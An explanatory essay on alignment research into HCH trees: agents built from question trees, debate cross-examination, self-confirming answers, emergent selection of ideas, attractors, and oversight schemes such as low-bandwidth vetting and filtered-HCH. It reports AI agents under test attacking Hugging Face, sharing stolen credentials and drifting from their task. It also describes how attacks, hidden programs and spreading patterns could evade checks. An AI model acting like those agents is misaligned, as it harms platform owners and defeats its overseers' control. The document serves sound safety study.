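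Ought's first solution is a pointer that participants can use only once and can't copy. Suppose &1 leads to the seller. If Hugh gives &1 to another copy of himself, he loses it. Whoever holds &1 can send one message, which uses it up, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2. So at most one participant at a time can write to the seller, and the messages form a single sequence. A copy who receives &5 won't know what the others have told the seller unless somebody includes the earlier messages.

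The other solution is to rerun the whole tree each time something happens, as in Ought's scheme for conversations with a user. If oₜ is the latest observation, sₜ is the notes from the last run and aₜ is the next message to the outside world, then each run computes

(aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = HCH(o₁, …, oₜ, sₜ).

The world then produces oₜ₊₁, partly in response to aₜ, and the tree runs again.

If one run takes 1,000 questions, ten full runs take 10,000. Ought suggests tracking which parts of the tree depend on the new observations and redoing only those. If each new message affected 50 questions, ten runs would take 1,000 + 9 × 50 = 1,450 questions.

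Either solution gives the tree the loop from action to observation that it lacked as an agent. When the tree could only answer questions, a user who moved a real marker on its advice had to report back after each move and could stop at any time. If software carries the messages, the tree can act, see the result and correct its course without waiting for anyone to ask again. It can then apply a stored goal and Hugh's knowledge of the world to real events instead of imagined ones.

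With single-use pointers, the loop can operate within a single run. A copy far down the tree can make an offer, read the reply and pass &2 to another copy, who makes a better offer, all before the Hugh at the top has answered or even learned of the negotiation. If the copies notice that vague offers get long, informative replies, each may send another vague offer. Together they may keep the seller writing for weeks, although none of them wants a long correspondence. If the tree runs again for each message, every message to the seller is the top Hugh's answer, and he can at least read it before it is sent if he opens all its pointers.

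A rerun with notes begins with a question like "What should the agent do next?" instead of one about a house. Donovan, in *What does "meta-execution without indirection" look like?*, said this is probably the difference between meta-execution, in which the tree works out each step an agent should take, and a simpler system that starts with the specific question someone wants answered. An operator who starts a tree with the general question has asked for an agent, so the tree can behave like one without having a goal of its own.

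Donovan also wondered whether this extra layer was mainly for security. It could help with messages from outside, which no copy of Hugh has written or checked. Ought points out that if reading a text would make Hugh malfunction, a group of copies might be able to examine it safely in small pieces.

### Whether participants should write to one another

A major argument for direct messages is that questions are often unclear. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues studied debates between human experts at OpenAI in 2019 and found that even seemingly simple phrases in physics had several reasonable meanings. They expected ambiguity whenever people take a small piece of an argument out of context, as Hugh does each time he asks a sub-question. For example, a copy asked to estimate the price of a second car may not know whether Hugh wants a new or used one.

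In a question-only tree, the copy can return "New or used?" as his answer, and Hugh can ask again with the missing detail. This is slow if only somebody much higher up knows the detail. A copy five levels down could message the top directly in one step, but without messages his query would have to go through four other participants, each of whom would have to give up on his own question and wait for a better one.

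Ought suggests that a copy could also clarify a question with a command called "reflect", which gives him a pointer to the record of the computation. The record may include the questions above his own. Instead of asking his parent which unit to use for an area, he can have other copies examine the record and report that square metres would be most useful. This works as long as the important information is in writing. But the copy can learn far more this way than he would from his parent's reply. If he could read the questions above his own, he might discover, as in Collman's example, that answering "42" would save the world, and give that answer when asked for the capital of France.

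Messages also help participants correct mistakes before those mistakes affect other work. If the copy checking train fares learns that the line is about to close, he can warn the copy who is planning Hugh's working week. But if he has misread the notice and tells 20 colleagues, the Hugh at the top may receive 20 reports with the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Two independent reports that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time, but if one writer believed the other, both are wrong 10% of the time. Copies of Hugh are never fully independent, because they share his blind spots, but they are more independent if they don't message each other.

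In debates run by Barnes and colleagues, one expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one before a judge who knew less than either. The dishonest expert often avoided refutation by changing what an ambiguous claim meant. The researchers therefore let each debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with one another, and show the judge any contradictions in their answers.

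In their worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, he claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and then that two lie "between 5 and 10". A copy of him, questioned separately, has to define "between" and says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 is a prime in that range, so the claim is false. If the definition had included 5, the claim would have been true, but the honest debater could have objected that the argument no longer supported his total.

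This kind of questioning also makes debate more powerful in theory. *AI safety via debate* showed that a polynomial-time judge working alone can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions the judge can check, but can decide any problem in PSPACE by listening to a debate between perfect players. Cross-examination raises this to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice too.

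This method works well in Ought's versions, where Hugh can put two different questions to @2 and compare the answers, because neither branch knows about the other. A continuing participant would remember the first question and could make his second answer fit it, and copies who could contact one another could coordinate their answers. A commenter on the debate research warned that even without contact, a debater might match another's answers by predicting them. Copies of Hugh would be unusually good at predicting one another, so their answers could be consistent but wrong.

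## Self-confirming answers and ideas that spread

Copies of Hugh can also agree because each answer depends on the other. Suppose a copy receives question A, "Is the survey of the house reliable?" He reasons that it is reliable if the surveyor is competent, so he asks question B, "Is the surveyor competent?" The copy who receives B knows of no other work by the surveyor, so he reasons that the surveyor is competent if the survey is reliable. He then asks question A, and the copies keep asking the same two questions forever.

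HCH's definition requires only that each answer be the one Hugh would give after hearing HCH's other answers. Two of the four possible combinations meet that requirement:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No, since a Hugh who heard "no" about the surveyor would distrust the survey |
| No | Yes | No, since a Hugh who heard "yes" about the surveyor would trust the survey |

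The definition doesn't favour either solution, and neither is based on evidence about the house. Some circular questions have no solution. If the copy who received B always gave the opposite of what he heard about A, all four combinations of answers would be contradictory. If Hugh tossed coins, there would again be a solution, in which each answer is "yes" half the time.

The solution a real system reaches can depend on where it starts. A commenter on Charlie Steiner's essay about the patterns that might take hold in a deep tree suggested picturing HCH as a table with one answer for every possible question. Hugh answers each question, consulting the table whenever he wants help, and writes his answers in a new table. He then repeats the process with the new table. A table is a solution if Hugh's new answers match the ones already in it.

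If the first table has "yes" for A and "no" for B, the next has "no" for A and "yes" for B, and the answers keep swapping. If Hugh replaces one answer at a time, starting with A leads to two noes and starting with B leads to two yeses. If message length is limited, there are only finitely many tables, so a deterministic Hugh must eventually settle or repeat a cycle, but this could take a very long time.

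### An answer that fits every question

In a comment on the original post by paulfchristiano, a reader called cousin_it raised an extreme version of this problem. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Call this answer u. If Hugh would write u in response to any question whenever the machine he consulted replied u, then

HCH(Q) = u for every question Q

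satisfies the definition. In cousin_it's milder example, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy could believe this on the word of another copy, without any of them having seen a proof. He also asked whether a system that only approximates HCH would find the right solution.

This comment led Christiano to concede that HCH isn't always uniquely defined and that somebody has to rule out the bad solutions. Some are easy to rule out. A universal answer requires Hugh to consult the machine about everything, so if he writes "12" when asked for seven plus five, u is no longer a solution. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, concluded that Hugh must only ask questions that are smaller than his own, in some sense that guarantees an end. Vaniver suggested passing down the whole list of questions so far, so that a copy could notice that A depends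 on B, B on C, and C on A. This works only if the copy recognises the repeated question, and he might not recognise "Did the surveyor do a good job?" as a repeat.

A countdown is cruder but always leaves HCH with exactly one solution. Each question carries a number. A copy who receives 8 may ask only questions marked 7, and a copy who receives 0 must answer alone. In the survey example, the last copy has no evidence, and whatever he writes determines every answer above him. If he guesses "yes", the Hugh at the top hears "yes" and can't tell that it began as a guess. "I can't tell" would be a much more useful answer, so the countdown still depends on Hugh admitting what he doesn't know.

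Steiner uses a scene from a Harry Potter novel by Yudkowsky to illustrate the danger of relying on consistency. Harry has a time machine and wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a slip of paper from his future self and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will send the same numbers back; otherwise, he will send back the next pair to try. He reasons that the only consistent slip is one with the right factors, 397 and 457. The slip that arrives has "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" written on it in shaky handwriting, and it alarms him so much that he copies it and sends it back. Harry had planned only for a blank slip or a pair of numbers. Anyone who relies on consistency to pick out HCH's answers must consider every message that Hugh would repeat, including messages unrelated to the question.

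Shared memory allows a milder form of circular reasoning. A note that advises families to wait before moving might cite the last twenty answers as support, even though the copies who wrote those answers were following the note. The events happen in order, so there is only one outcome, but the evidence is still circular.

### What a self-confirming answer lacks

A self-confirming answer can be wrong and hard to dislodge, but it isn't an agent. It lasts, which is one ingredient of a goal, but nothing chooses it for its effects. Suppose that telling people to distrust their surveys would bring more of them back to the tree. The copies who answered A and B would still say "yes", because neither answer depends on who comes back, so by the causal test the pair is no more an agent than the rock in the pipe.

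The definition also allows stranger solutions, in which the answers vary from question to question and steer whoever reads them. But something would have to find such a solution. In HCHᴾ, training might do this, because the predictor P will be right more often if its own output makes Hugh easy to forecast. Steiner pointed out that training can reward this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought preventing it might require expensive training on data that came largely from real people. A system that adjusted its answers to keep Hugh predictable would have a goal that neither Hugh nor its designers chose.

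That problem comes from the approximation. The ideal tree involves no training, so any search for answers that steer people would have to happen among the participants.

### The case for selection

Christiano described how this might happen in a January 2019 essay, "Universality and consequentialism within HCH". In Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced us, and so could be quite dangerous. Evolution has no aims of its own but has produced animals that do. Selection among ideas might likewise produce patterns that pursue aims, even if every participant only wanted to answer his question.

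Christiano hoped that a filtered version of HCH could recognise such patterns, which would require it to understand anything running on top of its own participants. He wrote in *Towards formalizing universality* that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this understanding.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The tree is vast, so participants come up with many ideas and copy them many times.
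- Participants copy ideas from message to message, with variations.
- Some variations spread better than others.
- The ideas that spread best act as if they had aims.

The premises about copying and spreading correspond to the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are that the members of a population differ, pass on their characteristics, and leave more or fewer successors because of those characteristics. The population does not have to be alive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies these conditions to AI systems and also discusses ideas that spread from person to person.

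**How much selection a vast tree allows.** If each participant asks ten sub-questions, a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ participants has about 100 levels. An idea that started at the top would pass through only about 100 people on its way to the bottom, whereas humans have had around 12,000 generations. An idea that gained 10% more readers than its rival at every level would have nearly 14,000 times as many after 100 levels. That is a large advantage, but 100 rounds of copying leave little room for small improvements to add up to something complicated.

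There could be far more rounds of copying if Hugh asked his questions one after another. He might include what he learned from the first answer in the second question, and the copies of him below might do the same. An idea could then spread through one branch after another, and people could copy it in sequence almost as many times as there are participants. The same parents would have to pass it on repeatedly.

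Ideas may not be copied accurately enough to spread intact, because Hugh doesn't usually repeat messages word for word. If he garbled an idea beyond recognition one time in twenty, it would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 successive copies. Pointers preserve the exact words, but a participant who forwards a text without opening it can't improve it. Variation may also be scarce, because a deterministic Hugh always gives the same answer to the same question. New versions of an idea have to come from copies of Hugh working on different problems.

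**Why some ideas would spread better.** Hugh asks sub-questions to get help, so he has little reason to include anything irrelevant. In companies and governments, ideas can spread because they help people get promoted or win arguments about money. This may not apply to HCH, because copies of Hugh have the same values and the ideal tree has no shortage of copies. Hubinger's hope that people can keep selection among ideas out of HCH seems most reasonable here.

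But even helpful advice can spread for reasons other than its helpfulness. Suppose Hugh adds to a question, "Before you answer, ask two more copies, and tell them to do the same." This is sensible if the question is difficult. Every copy who follows this advice passes it on to two more, whereas a copy who is told "Answer at once if you are sure" may not pass that advice on at all. A few levels down, the advice to ask more copies may be far more common, even if it has stopped improving the answers. This can happen without any copy of Hugh wanting a larger tree. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a much worse example from history, the spread of Nazism, which did no good even for the people it promised to help.

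An idea can spread very well without any plan, as jokes do. The advice to ask two more copies spreads by a fixed rule that would stay the same even if something else began to work better. Selection would have to keep producing and testing new versions of the advice before we could say that it was adjusting to its circumstances as if it had aims.

An idea could spread faster if Hugh planned how to spread it. If he came to believe that the future of the world depended on convincing other people, he would start to think about how to convince them. A belief about what is best for one village would give him much less reason to do so. Ambitious ideas might therefore spread especially well among people who think about consequences. But a Hugh who had adopted such an ambition would hold the goal himself, so it wouldn't be emergent. For nobody to hold the goal, participants would have to pass on habits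 or rules without seeing what they served. Hugh then wouldn't be planning how to spread them, so they would have to improve mostly by trial and error.

After summarising Christiano's essay, Shah said he didn't understand it well enough to have an opinion. He wanted a more concrete example of how malicious optimisation could run "on top of" HCH, even when the people in it see only a small set of inputs on which they are secure. The Turing machine proofs don't provide one, because they assume that somebody has given the participants instructions. The advice to ask two more copies could arise by accident, but it mostly wastes work.

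### An illustration with numbers

A simple branching model shows when an idea can spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant asks ten sub-questions and that one participant has picked up an idea. That participant and everyone who receives the idea include it in each of their sub-questions with probability p, independently of the others. On average, each person who has the idea passes it on to 10p others.

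| Probability of including the idea | Average number of people who receive it from each carrier | Average number of carriers ten levels down | Chance that it eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 59,049 | 3% |

These figures assume that the tree is infinitely deep. The 16% in the third row comes from solving q = (0.8 + 0.2q)¹⁰, where q is the chance that the idea dies out. For that to happen, each of the ten sub-questions must either leave the idea out, with probability 0.8, or start a new line of carriers that eventually dies out, with probability 0.2q.

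When p = 0.2, the number of people carrying an idea doubles at each level, but the number of participants grows tenfold, so carriers make up a shrinking share of the tree. Ten levels below the first carrier, about one in ten million of the ten billion people has the idea.

To matter outside the tree, the idea must also travel back up to the top answer. Suppose it starts with a copy of Hugh ten levels below the top. However many people below him pick it up, their answers can reach the top only through him. Each of the ten people above him must then keep the idea in his own answer. If each keeps it with probability 0.2, the idea reaches the top about one time in ten million, and if the probability is 0.9, it reaches the top 35% of the time.

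An idea that many copies have independently has a better chance, because each parent hears from ten people. Suppose that one in a million copies at the bottom thinks of it unprompted, and that a parent takes it up from each answer containing it with probability 0.2. If r is the chance that an answer at one level contains the idea, the chance one level higher is

1 − (1 − 0.2r)¹⁰,

which is about 2r while r is small. Ten levels up, about one answer in a thousand contains the idea. After 20 levels the figure is 52%, and after 25 it is 84%. If parents take it up with probability 0.05 instead, the chance halves at each level and is about one in a trillion after 20. The ideas most likely to reach the top are therefore ones that Hugh tends to think of anyway and likes to repeat.

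The model treats each person's decision as independent, which is unrealistic for copies of one man. If a wording persuades one copy, it will probably persuade most copies in a similar position, so the true probability that a particular message persuades a copy may be close to either zero or one.

Shared memory makes it much easier for an idea to spread. If 10,000 participants read a note and 5% of them write a version of it elsewhere in the store, they add 500 new notes. With that many readers per note, an idea can persist even if only one reader in 10,000 repeats it, whereas in the tree one in ten must. A participant just below the top can also read the note directly, so the idea doesn't have to climb level by level.

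*Interactive Alignment* (2026) lists similar requirements for evolution among AI agents. The agents must affect one another and people outside, the files that guide their behaviour must change, and success must let them spread the changed files. The paper finds direct counterparts of the first two in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board, and their ideas of their task diverged. One wrote that its task had begun as an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another seems to have treated the other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". This is good evidence that a shared board can change what agents take their task to be, but selection would also require the more successful versions to spread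 further.

### Patterns that repair themselves

Steiner's essay concerns a question-only tree in which each participant has about two weeks to think. He asked which patterns would last as messages passed from one person to the next. He called these patterns attractors, a term from the study of systems that change over time. An attractor here is a fairly small set of messages where anyone who receives one will send another from the same set. For example, if very sad text makes Hugh write very sad text, sad messages form an attractor. Careful answers might form one too, if reading good reasoning helps Hugh reason well.

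For attractors to matter much, the tree must be deep enough for messages to settle into them, and there must not be so many tiny attractors that we learn nothing from knowing about them. The questions passed down the tree must also come to an end. If Hugh responds to every question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and to every question about drugs by asking about vaccines, he will never answer either. A sad tree can still finish if the copies at the bottom write sad answers without asking anything further.

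Answers passed up the tree are harder to analyse, because what Hugh writes depends on his own question as well as on the replies. Steiner therefore allowed for patterns that persist only with high probability. A pattern with a 10% chance of disappearing at each level lasts about ten levels on average. A pattern can last forever if its risk of disappearing falls quickly enough from level to level. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has a 50% chance of never disappearing, but with risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is certain to disappear eventually.

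When a message strays a little from a lasting pattern, the next person's natural reaction restores the pattern. Suppose a precise sequence of flashing lights made people reproduce it. A single wrong flash might stop it from working, and nothing would correct the mistake. But if someone in a gloomy exchange writes a slightly less gloomy message, the next person may well respond to the remaining gloom. Steiner concluded that the biggest attractors would look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". This answers the objection about garbled copies, since Hugh doesn't need to preserve the words if he keeps recreating the mood or the argument.

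Most of Steiner's guesses about these attractors are familiar. A way of framing a problem could persist because each copy of Hugh thinks in the terms he was given, though he would have accepted other terms just as readily. An argument that everyone should work on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem, could spread because people found it convincing. A tone of voice could spread from message to message. Hugh might also pass on a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory despite resolving to stick to the task. The essay *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes comparable patterns in language models, including in conversations between two copies of the same model.

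Most of these patterns are not bad in themselves, and Steiner didn't assume that anyone in the tree was malicious. He expected the patterns to make HCH's answers worse, since they would last because of human psychology rather than good reasoning. If Hugh tried to compensate by asking his copies for every argument that might change his mind, he would mostly receive the attractors.

A pattern that repairs itself is more robust than a self-confirming answer, but self-repair isn't enough to give it a goal. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. The gloomy messages would have a goal only if they changed in whatever way kept the tree gloomy, for instance by shifting to new subjects once the old ones stopped upsetting Hugh. Selection might produce such adaptation, but a pattern can be an attractor without it.

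Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much attractors matter. One thought they were a smaller problem than ordinary human incompetence, since HCH is "basically a giant bureaucracy" and people are bad at running those. Another argued that if a reliable imitation of us would end up in a strange attractor, our own research must be heading for one too. Steiner accepted that human history might have attractors but thought HCH was more vulnerable, because its participants all have the same psychology and pass one another far less information than a person carries over from one day to the next. Participants also expect answers from one another, whereas a person can carry over thoughts that don't answer anything. The critic replied that the last difference isn't real, because participants can ask for useful thoughts instead of a final answer. He also suggested filling the tree with many different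 people.

The essay changed David Udell's mind about what to worry about. He had been picturing texts that affected Hugh the way flashing lights cause seizures, and had compared them to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Steiner replied that the comparison was somewhat misleading. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Attractors need no adversary, because human nature already leads people to them, but a change in how the system works is more likely to get rid of them. Udell agreed and said he had updated significantly, assuming that nobody created an adversary inside the tree. Another commenter asked about adversaries outside it, such as a hostile AI that composed an innocent-looking message to set off trouble within HCH. Udell said he had been imagining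 a world in which no such AI had access to the tree yet.

### Could a process inside an imitator take over?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues against a related fear, that an AI system that learns to imitate people would probably cause human extinction. It replies to six arguments for this conclusion. In most of them, some process inside the imitator takes control of the imitator for purposes of its own. Cohen and Hutter first object that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept our extinction if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes it to be a good one.

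In one of the arguments Cohen and Hutter reject, an imitator contains a part that decides what to pay attention to, and this part might realise that it could predict people better if it controlled the world. They reply that, as far as the part could tell from experience, its choices had only ever affected the computation it was part of. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that its choices affect nothing else. A theory in which they also affect the Earth would be more complicated and explain the past no better, so the part would have no reason to try to take over.

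They make a similar point about planning. An imitator may have to work out how a person would plan to manufacture computers, but the resulting plan is only a set of values in its memory until something acts on it, for example by sending emails and spending money. They also doubt that a hostile process could survive training by behaving well throughout. During training it would only approve the output of whatever part was doing the imitating, which takes no intelligence, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. Cohen and Hutter say this last argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the system.

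They don't discuss HCH, and their simple objection doesn't carry over to it. We know a good deal about what individual humans do with power, but nobody has seen what 10¹⁰⁰ copies of one person would do together. If the ideal tree produced harmful answers, a perfect imitation of it would produce them too. The objection is more relevant to the early rounds of iterated amplification, but as the assistants improve, the model has to imitate something less and less like any person we know.

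The argument about simple theories is also weaker inside the tree. Every copy of Hugh knows there is a world outside and somebody will probably act on the top answer. A pattern that used his knowledge wouldn't depend on its own experience for information about the world. But Cohen and Hutter's point about experience does apply to selection within a single run. Ideas spread through the tree because of their effect on copies of Hugh, and they may have no special power over other readers. Memory that lasts between questions would change this, because notes could then spread according to how outside readers had reacted.

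A plan somewhere in the tree is harmless until someone carries it out, just as it is in an imitator. But people consult HCH because they want to act on its answers, so they might soon carry out a plan that reached the top. The argument about the rock doesn't apply to the ideal tree, because the tree isn't trained and a useless idea disappears only if participants stop repeating it. In a model trained to imitate the tree, the same training pressure could even have the opposite effect. If a pattern had already shaped the tree's answers, training would preserve its effects, because a model that left them out would imitate the tree less accurately.

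## Restricting messages and checking the tree

An idea can spread through the tree only if copies of Hugh read and react to it. One safeguard is therefore to show each copy so little that people can test beforehand how he would react to anything he might see.

### Messages small enough to vet

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes two ways a copy might turn against the group. It might happen by chance, say on one day in a million, and then the other copies can outvote the one that turned. Or a clever argument might turn the copy, and the same argument would probably turn every other copy that read it. Christiano calls a sequence of messages that turns copies in this second way an attack. He hopes that even the simplest attack is fairly complicated, so that the tree can break every question into pieces too simple to contain one.

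Christiano also estimated how many simple questions people could test. Someone who composed a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. If they concentrated on suspicious questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking at random, which would make their year of work equal to between 20 million and two billion random tries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. Even a random search of 10⁸ questions would have a 37% chance of missing an attack that turns up on average once in 10⁸.

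The researcher William Saunders called this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight and calculated how tight the limits would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a limit of 10⁸ possible messages allows two words, and a limit of 10³⁰ allows about seven. Under the lower limit, Hugh couldn't read a question as short as "What would a second car cost?" The system therefore needs pointers to handle messages that exceed the limit.

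If Hugh can only see 10⁸ different inputs, somebody could write down his response to each and replace him with the list. Saunders imagined a safety team writing such a lookup table, in which each entry lists the sub-questions to ask and gives simple code for combining the answers. At a minute per entry, the table would take one person about 830 years of full-time work, or a team of 1,000 about ten months. If the table were too long to write, the team could instead write a manual and train somebody to follow it. Saunders compared this to translation, where nobody could list the German for every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

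Wei Dai, who commented on many of Christiano's proposals, objected that this gives up much of what made HCH attractive. People had hoped that a system that learned to reason like humans would handle problems its designers had not foreseen. With a table, the designers must again find and solve every important problem of reasoning before they build anything. The same is true of a manual if the person following it only produces the answers the table would have contained.

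Saunders partly agreed. He pointed out that a person with a manual could still understand a question with a typo, and that the team could add misspelt questions and a thousand sanity checks to the table. But he admitted that someone who sees so little can't notice or correct much.

Christiano accepted that the tree would lose some abilities. In an example he credits to Dai, a person who knows French translates a sentence without being able to say how, so nobody can divide the task into steps. If no copy reads the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and eventually the tree may only be able to recommend a dictionary. No one can read the result and notice that it sounds wrong, either. We can infer that advice about houses would suffer in the same way, because no copy would see a whole letter to the family and notice that it read like a sales pitch.

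### Long arguments in short messages

Udell had suggested that converting someone to a new view of the world is much harder in 280 characters than in a book. Collman replied that the first 280 characters only have to get Hugh to ask a question whose answer will take him a little further toward that view, and the next answer can do the same. He thought this would still be difficult, but not obviously impossible.

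A limit of 280 characters is also very loose by Christiano's standards. At one bit per character, a common estimate for English, it allows about 10⁸⁴ messages. But even a much tighter limit on each message wouldn't meet Collman's objection. If Hugh reads a question and ten answers, each from a vetted set of 10⁸, he may have seen any of 10⁸⁸ sequences, which nobody has tested. So the limit has to cover everything a participant sees before he disappears.

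That is possible in a question-only tree or one with pointers to data, where a copy can read the little he is allowed to see, take one step and leave the rest to others. It is hardly compatible with follow-up messages, because a participant who remembers a conversation accumulates everything he has read, and after a few exchanges the total is no longer in the vetted set. The same happens when a participant opens one note after another in a shared store.

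Even if the limit covers everything and no copy of Hugh is ever persuaded of anything harmful, the tree as a whole could still carry out a harmful plan. In Hubinger's construction with pointers, a participant needs to see only a state and a symbol, because everything else can stay behind them. Some Turing machines that can run any program have fewer than 30 rules, so 30 harmless, vetted messages would be enough to run a program that nobody had vetted.

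Without pointers, the limit would allow at most 10⁸ different questions, so people could in principle read HCH's answer to every one. A tree that emulated an agent by recomputing its past states would run out of questions within about 10,000 steps. But the tree couldn't do much else either, because two words are too few to describe a task like a house move. Pointers make such short messages useful, but they also remove the limit on how much the messages can convey in total.

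A critic of Christiano's approach made a similar point about outside inputs. A text might contain a hidden program and lead the system to run it, even if no single participant made a mistake. Participants who see less of the text are less likely to notice the program.

### Making each decision in pieces

In the setups described so far, Hugh decides for himself what to do with what he sees. In meta-execution, a second tree of copies of Hugh makes each of those decisions, and none of these copies has to read the question that the decision is about. Ought describes meta-execution as a way for the participants to understand a computation before it happens, through careful planning.

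Suppose the main tree is about to ask Hugh "Roof sound?" Normally he would read this and ask a copy what the survey says about the roof. With meta-execution, that one step goes like this:

1. The top copy in the second tree sees "What should a participant do next in situation #1?" He leaves #1 closed and asks another copy what kind of situation it is.
2. The second copy opens #1 and reads "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". He asks other copies what #2 and #3 mean.
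3. The copy who opens #2 reads "The word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5". With help from copies who look at the letters, he finds that the word names part of a building, and he returns a pointer to a description of that part.
4. Other copies work on #3 and report that the question is whether the thing is in good condition.
5. The top copy now knows that somebody wants to know the condition of part of a building. He replies that the participant should ask what the survey says about the part behind the pointer.

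The main tree then asks that question. When the answer arrives, the second tree starts again with a new situation. If each decision takes 50 participants, a main tree with 1,000 decisions needs 50,000 participants. If a third tree makes the second tree's decisions in the same way, the total is 2.5 million.

Christiano illustrated the benefit of restricting messages with a Hugh who malfunctions whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each word goes to a different copy of Hugh, the phrase does no harm. An attacker would have to get the copies to put the words together themselves, which is probably much harder.

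Arguments are harder to take apart safely, because somebody must eventually judge whether the conclusion follows. A copy could consider whether #3 follows from #1 and #2 without opening them, but he would often have to open them. Christiano later added a note to this proposal saying that he still found the general approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

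For any of this to help, the pieces must really be simpler than the whole. Christiano offered a provisional measure. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to produce a question at random, would produce Q. The complexity of Q in bits is then

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q),

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. Half the time, this person picks a random question and then one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. "When did #1 happen?" could arise from questions about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or almost any other event, so it is common and therefore simple. A sub-question is simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions it could have come from. When N is 16 this is 1/32, so the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was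 sure that this was not the right definition, and hoped that somebody would find a better one.

By this measure, a question is safer for Hugh if he can't guess what it is for, but then he can't object to its purpose either. In Christiano's example of what may follow, one copy answers the question "What does the user want?", and another works out what behaviour would be best according to that answer. Both are being helpful, but together they make the tree pursue one description of the user's values, which may be wrong. If the first copy answers that the family wants the lowest possible monthly cost, the tree might search very cleverly for ways to house them in a damp basement. This comes close to emergent agency, since no copy of Hugh wants the family to live as cheaply as possible whatever the conditions.

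Christiano concluded that participants can't prevent this just by being sensible. They would have to know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and he regarded that as an important unsolved problem.

### A tree that checks its own transcripts

Christiano also proposed using HCH to check its own work before releasing an answer. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter describes two procedures that call each other, filtered-HCH and Filter.

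Filtered-HCH takes a question and returns an answer, as HCH does:

1. Hugh answers the question, using filtered-HCH for his sub-questions.
2. The transcript goes to Filter.
3. If Filter finds no problem, filtered-HCH returns Hugh's answer. Otherwise it returns the symbol ⟂, which means that it has withheld the answer.

Filter takes a transcript and returns a verdict:

1. It uses filtered-HCH to find the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
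2. It uses filtered-HCH again to decide whether, given this argument, people should treat the transcript as problematic.
3. It carries out this check three times and goes by the majority.

Suppose the transcript ends with advice to wait before moving house. The best argument against this advice might be that all the evidence for it comes from twenty earlier answers that relied on the same note. Hugh trusted those answers when he wrote his own, but the checkers treat everything in the transcript as if it came from a stranger.

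Since each procedure calls the other, the calls must get smaller, or the checks on the checks would never end. Some runs must therefore be too small to check, and at that level people have to trust Hugh by himself.

The checkers also have to understand what they check. A pattern that manipulates Hugh contains, in some sense, information about why the manipulation should work, and filtered-HCH needs that information too. Christiano calls a system universal for a class of computations if we would trust its beliefs whatever those computations reported. *Towards formalizing universality* describes the aim as a system that is "better-informed than any particular simpler computation".

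A deceptive computation wouldn't report its beliefs honestly, so Christiano also counts any beliefs that one could reasonably infer from its code and memory. An inference isn't reasonable if it supplies all the knowledge itself. For example, a program that always prints "yes" answers correctly when somebody asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it doesn't know any number theory.

To compare two sets of beliefs, write E₁[X] for the checker's estimate of some quantity X, E₂[X] for the estimate of the computation it is checking, and E for our own expectations. The checker's beliefs dominate if, for every quantity X and any information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

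E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Whatever we learn about what the program and the checker believe, our best estimate of X is the one we expect the checker to give. If the program expects a roof to last 20 years and the checker expects eight, our estimate is eight. Christiano didn't require the checker to be more accurate than the program about everything, because a true fact can mislead. For example, a damp patch might make a careful surveyor doubt a sound house.

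This definition depends on what we would trust, so, as Shah pointed out, a checker could satisfy it by being convincing for bad reasons. He thought, but wasn't sure, that Christiano hoped to solve this with the filter and by restricting Hugh to a small set of safe inputs. If so, the safeguards depend on one another, because the filter only works if nobody has manipulated Hugh, and small messages were supposed to prevent that.

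Hubinger found another gap. A system might search for ways to betray its users, and training might then compress the results into something like a lookup table, which has no beliefs for the checker to match. He concluded that the checker has to understand the entire process that produced the table.

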